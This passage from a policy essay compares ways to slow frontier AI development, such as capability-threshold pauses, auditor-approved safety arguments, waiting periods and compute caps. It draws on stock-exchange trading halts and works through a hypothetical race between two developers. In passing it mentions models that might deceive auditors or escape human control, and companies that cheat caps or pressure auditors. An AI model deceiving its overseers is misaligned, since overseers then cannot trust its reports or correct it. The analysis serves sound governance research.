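Hautsch and Horvath concluded that having a pause rule matters more than how long the pause lasts. The European data are less clear. Price variation fell by 23% after Xetra's interruptions, which lasted about two minutes, and by 20% after Madrid's, which lasted about five. Clapham and colleagues also ran a regression that favoured shorter interruptions, but it controlled for differences between the exchanges, so its estimate relies mainly on the random half-minute at the end of each interruption. Longer interruptions were associated with a smaller loss of liquidity, measured by the size of orders near the current price.

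A useful lesson from trading halts is that a longer stop gives people more reason to rush to act before it starts or to avoid triggering it. We can't use this evidence to decide how long an AI pause should last, because trading programs can reassess a price in seconds, while researchers may need months to find out why a model behaves dangerously.

Xetra also has a release rule that combines time with a condition. According to Deutsche Börse's *Protective Mechanisms*, an interruption lasts for a minimum period and then usually ends at a random moment. If the likely price is still outside a wider range, the interruption continues until staff end it manually. Such extensions were rare, as only five of the 2,337 Xetra interruptions in the study's sample lasted longer than 150 seconds.

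An AI pause could likewise have a minimum length and then continue until reviewers accepted a safety argument. A fixed end date would be easier to check, but the pause might end before anyone had made the model safer. The comparison with Xetra is weak, however, because traders nearly always agree on a price within minutes, whereas nobody knows whether researchers can produce a convincing safety argument. A conditional pause should therefore have set dates on which officials must publicly decide whether to renew it, so that it doesn't continue indefinitely by default.

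### Who measures

AI developers mostly assess their own models, whereas stock exchanges don't rely on sellers to report whether the index has fallen 7%. METR's dispute with Anthropic shows how much the choice of assessment method can matter near a threshold.

AI Futures Project wants governments either to learn to measure frontier capabilities themselves or to give outside groups access to unreleased models. For rules on computing power, Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish externally audited figures. These would appear first in the safety frameworks that California requires, then in financial disclosures, where the risk of legal penalties for false statements would give executives a strong reason to check the numbers themselves.

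The case for having outsiders measure whether a developer has reached the threshold is strong, because the developer can gain billions from a favourable result. But outside measurement takes time and gives more people access to valuable secrets, and auditors may go easy on companies that pay them. Research on financial markets adds little here, since economists have not compared neutral measurement with a system in which traders measure prices themselves.

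### Four designs compared

Lifland suggests comparing proposals by whether the slowdown depends on a condition, what safeguards it requires, which inputs to AI research it restricts, and what someone must verify. The table compares four designs using a simplified version of these criteria.

| Design | What starts the restriction | What it restricts | What outsiders must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold pause | A model reaches a set capability | Training, internal use or release | How capable the model is |
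| Safety-argument pause | Auditors do not accept the developer's argument | Release and further development | Whether the argument is sound |
| Waiting period | A developer finishes a new model | Use of that model for AI research | Which models do the research |
| Research cap | Nothing; it always applies | Computing power for capability research | What all the company's computers are doing |

A threshold pause requires the least judgement once everyone agrees on the test, but it applies equally to well-protected and badly protected models. A safety-argument pause avoids this problem because it depends on an assessment of the risk itself, but it is also the most disputed of the four types.

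### The case against safety arguments

In a post for the AI Futures Project, Westover describes a version in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If it cannot, it must stop development until it has dealt with their concerns.

Westover first objects that this rule may take effect too late. It focuses on the release of dangerous models, but someone could steal a company's algorithms and misuse them even if the company released nothing. A promise to stop later also does little to persuade rivals, who have more reason to trust a company that is already slowing down. If the danger appears suddenly, there may be no time to negotiate an international agreement.

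The second objection, from Westover, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve. They could officially approve dangerous development, favour some companies over others, or stop development for too long, which would delay the benefits of AI and might let an adversary get ahead.

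The rule could also make evidence of danger harder to get. A company that might have to stop after a bad result has less reason to release its models or run them on tasks where they might misbehave, such as cybersecurity tests. People outside the company would then know less about what its newest models can do.

Westover's preferred temporary measures are:

- a six-month wait before developers may use a new model for AI research;
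- a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for this research; or
- a cap on computing power for AI research, perhaps at zero or 10% of what companies have at the end of 2026.

These measures could be used together.

### The case for safety arguments

In August, AI Futures Project said its "best guess as to the ideal regulatory regime" was a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors. Its example was a limit of 1% existential risk per month. If the risk stayed at that limit for a year, the total would be about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²), so officials would need to choose the number very carefully.

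Basing the trigger on assessed risk would reward companies for making AI safer. They might all agree to use algorithms that were ten times less efficient but much easier to control, because this would lower each company's assessed risk. A research cap would not reward them for this. Companies could also advance when they had a strong safety argument, which would give researchers more time to use capable models for safety work. Amodei favours tying progress to safeguards for the same reason.

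The two positions are compatible. In August, the group warned that its ideal system would take longer to prepare and might be hard to run well. Westover says such a system is not ready now and the need to slow down is urgent. He also thinks officials should consider risk assessments under any plan.

A broader rule would answer some of his objections. Auditors could require arguments about training, internal use and theft as well as release, and could run the tests that a company would rather avoid. They could also demand the argument before a large training run begins, which would help with the problem of pausing too late. But they would still need a way to judge a model that might be deceiving them. The rule could become an indefinite pause if they rejected every weak argument, and might never cause a pause if they accepted the best argument available.

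The main question is whether auditors can refuse to let development resume when the evidence is unclear and a delay costs billions. No market evidence tests this, because staff who reopen trading in a share don't have to prove that its new price is safe.

### Whether the other designs avoid a threshold

Amodei's version of a waiting period still needs a capability threshold because it applies only to models that are "significantly" more capable than earlier ones, not to every new model. If officials counted a gain of 10 points on some test as significant, a developer could release four updates worth 5 points each without triggering the wait, unless officials added the gains together.

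The AI Futures Project's version depends on the model's age instead. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least some set time earlier, perhaps nine months. A date is easier to check than a capability, but someone still has to decide when training finished. If every small update restarts the clock, developers must also wait to use a version that fixes a safety problem. If small updates don't count, developers can use them to add new abilities to an old model.

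A research cap shifts the dispute to what counts as research, which Larsen and Dean admit is hard to define precisely. They propose that AI systems and people classify each computing job, and that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they classed as harmless. If 5% of the supposedly harmless computing power were going to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 79% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

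Larsen and Dean think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat, though an error that size could still matter under a tight cap.

Another proposal from the AI Futures Project avoids part of this problem. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power for serving customers and 25% for safety work. They would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors would not need to decide whether each project was really about safety, because a company would gain little advantage from capability research that its rivals could read.

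*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* identifies two further weaknesses. A company could split into several firms, each with its own cap, so regulators would have to count related firms together. And if the cap limits only the largest companies, smaller ones can catch up.

Both designs therefore move the threshold instead of removing it, but this still helps. A company that reaches a research cap can't use more computing power for research, but nothing sudden happens, so it has little reason to race to that point. It has much more reason to relabel research as other work, which makes auditing more important than precise capability tests.

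### One case under all four designs

Suppose it is January 1. Developer A will finish a model that crosses a dangerous capability threshold on March 1, and its rival B will finish a similar model on April 1. They have equal computing power, and each uses 60% of it for capability research. With a quarter of the computing power, research goes about half as fast, which is close to what Parrack's comparison of American and Chinese companies implies.

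The table assumes that each rule applies equally to both companies and that neither company cheats. The threshold pause lasts three months, auditors take six weeks to accept a safety argument, the waiting period is 90 days, and the cap is 15% from January 1.

| Design | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold pause | Stops March 1, resumes June 1 | Stops April 1, resumes July 1 |
| Safety-argument pause | Stops March 1, resumes mid-April | Stops April 1, resumes mid-May |
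| Waiting period | Uses its new model for research from May 30 | Uses its new model for research from June 30 |
| Research cap | Crosses the threshold May 1 | Crosses the threshold July 1 |

A stays ahead of B in every case. Under the cap, the gap grows to two months, but only because B needs twice as long to do the same work. The designs differ more in the incentives they give the companies before March.

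If the threshold pause stopped both companies as soon as A crossed, B would be stuck one month behind until June 1, so both would want to speed up before the pause. Even if A stopped serving customers and put all its computing power into research, it would reach the threshold only about two weeks sooner, so it would probably be more tempted to cut safety tests. If only A had to stop, it would have more reason to delay the test that would show it had crossed.

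Under the safety-argument pause, A has a good reason to spend January and February preparing its evidence. If auditors reject its first argument and it needs two more months, it resumes in mid-June, a month after B. That risk gives A a strong incentive to make its model safer, but also to pressure the auditors. A could tell them that a rejection would give the lead to a less careful rival. If neither company can make a good argument, both stop indefinitely.

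Under the waiting period, A would gain less by rushing than by persuading officials that its March model was a minor update, which would let it use the model for research three months sooner. The rule would slow the development of A's next model, but it would do nothing about customers who misused the March model, because A could still sell it from March 1.

The research cap delays A's crossing of the threshold by two months, even if nobody knows where the threshold is. If A secretly used 30% of its computing power for research instead of 15%, it would cross in late March, before an audit might catch it. If the cap applied only to A, B would cross on April 1 and take the lead.

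Even if both companies obeyed the cap, A would still cross the threshold on May 1, and the cap would not require it to stop. A cap can provide time to prepare, but a government that expects a sudden danger also needs a way to halt work on a particular model. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* accepts that a full pause could be right if harm would appear abruptly or no reliable warning signs existed. It also suggests raising a company's cap when officials approve its safety argument. Here, A and B could work under the 15% cap from January and prepare their arguments before May. If auditors then rejected A's argument, A would have to stop work on the dangerous model, but it would have had four months to prepare instead of two.
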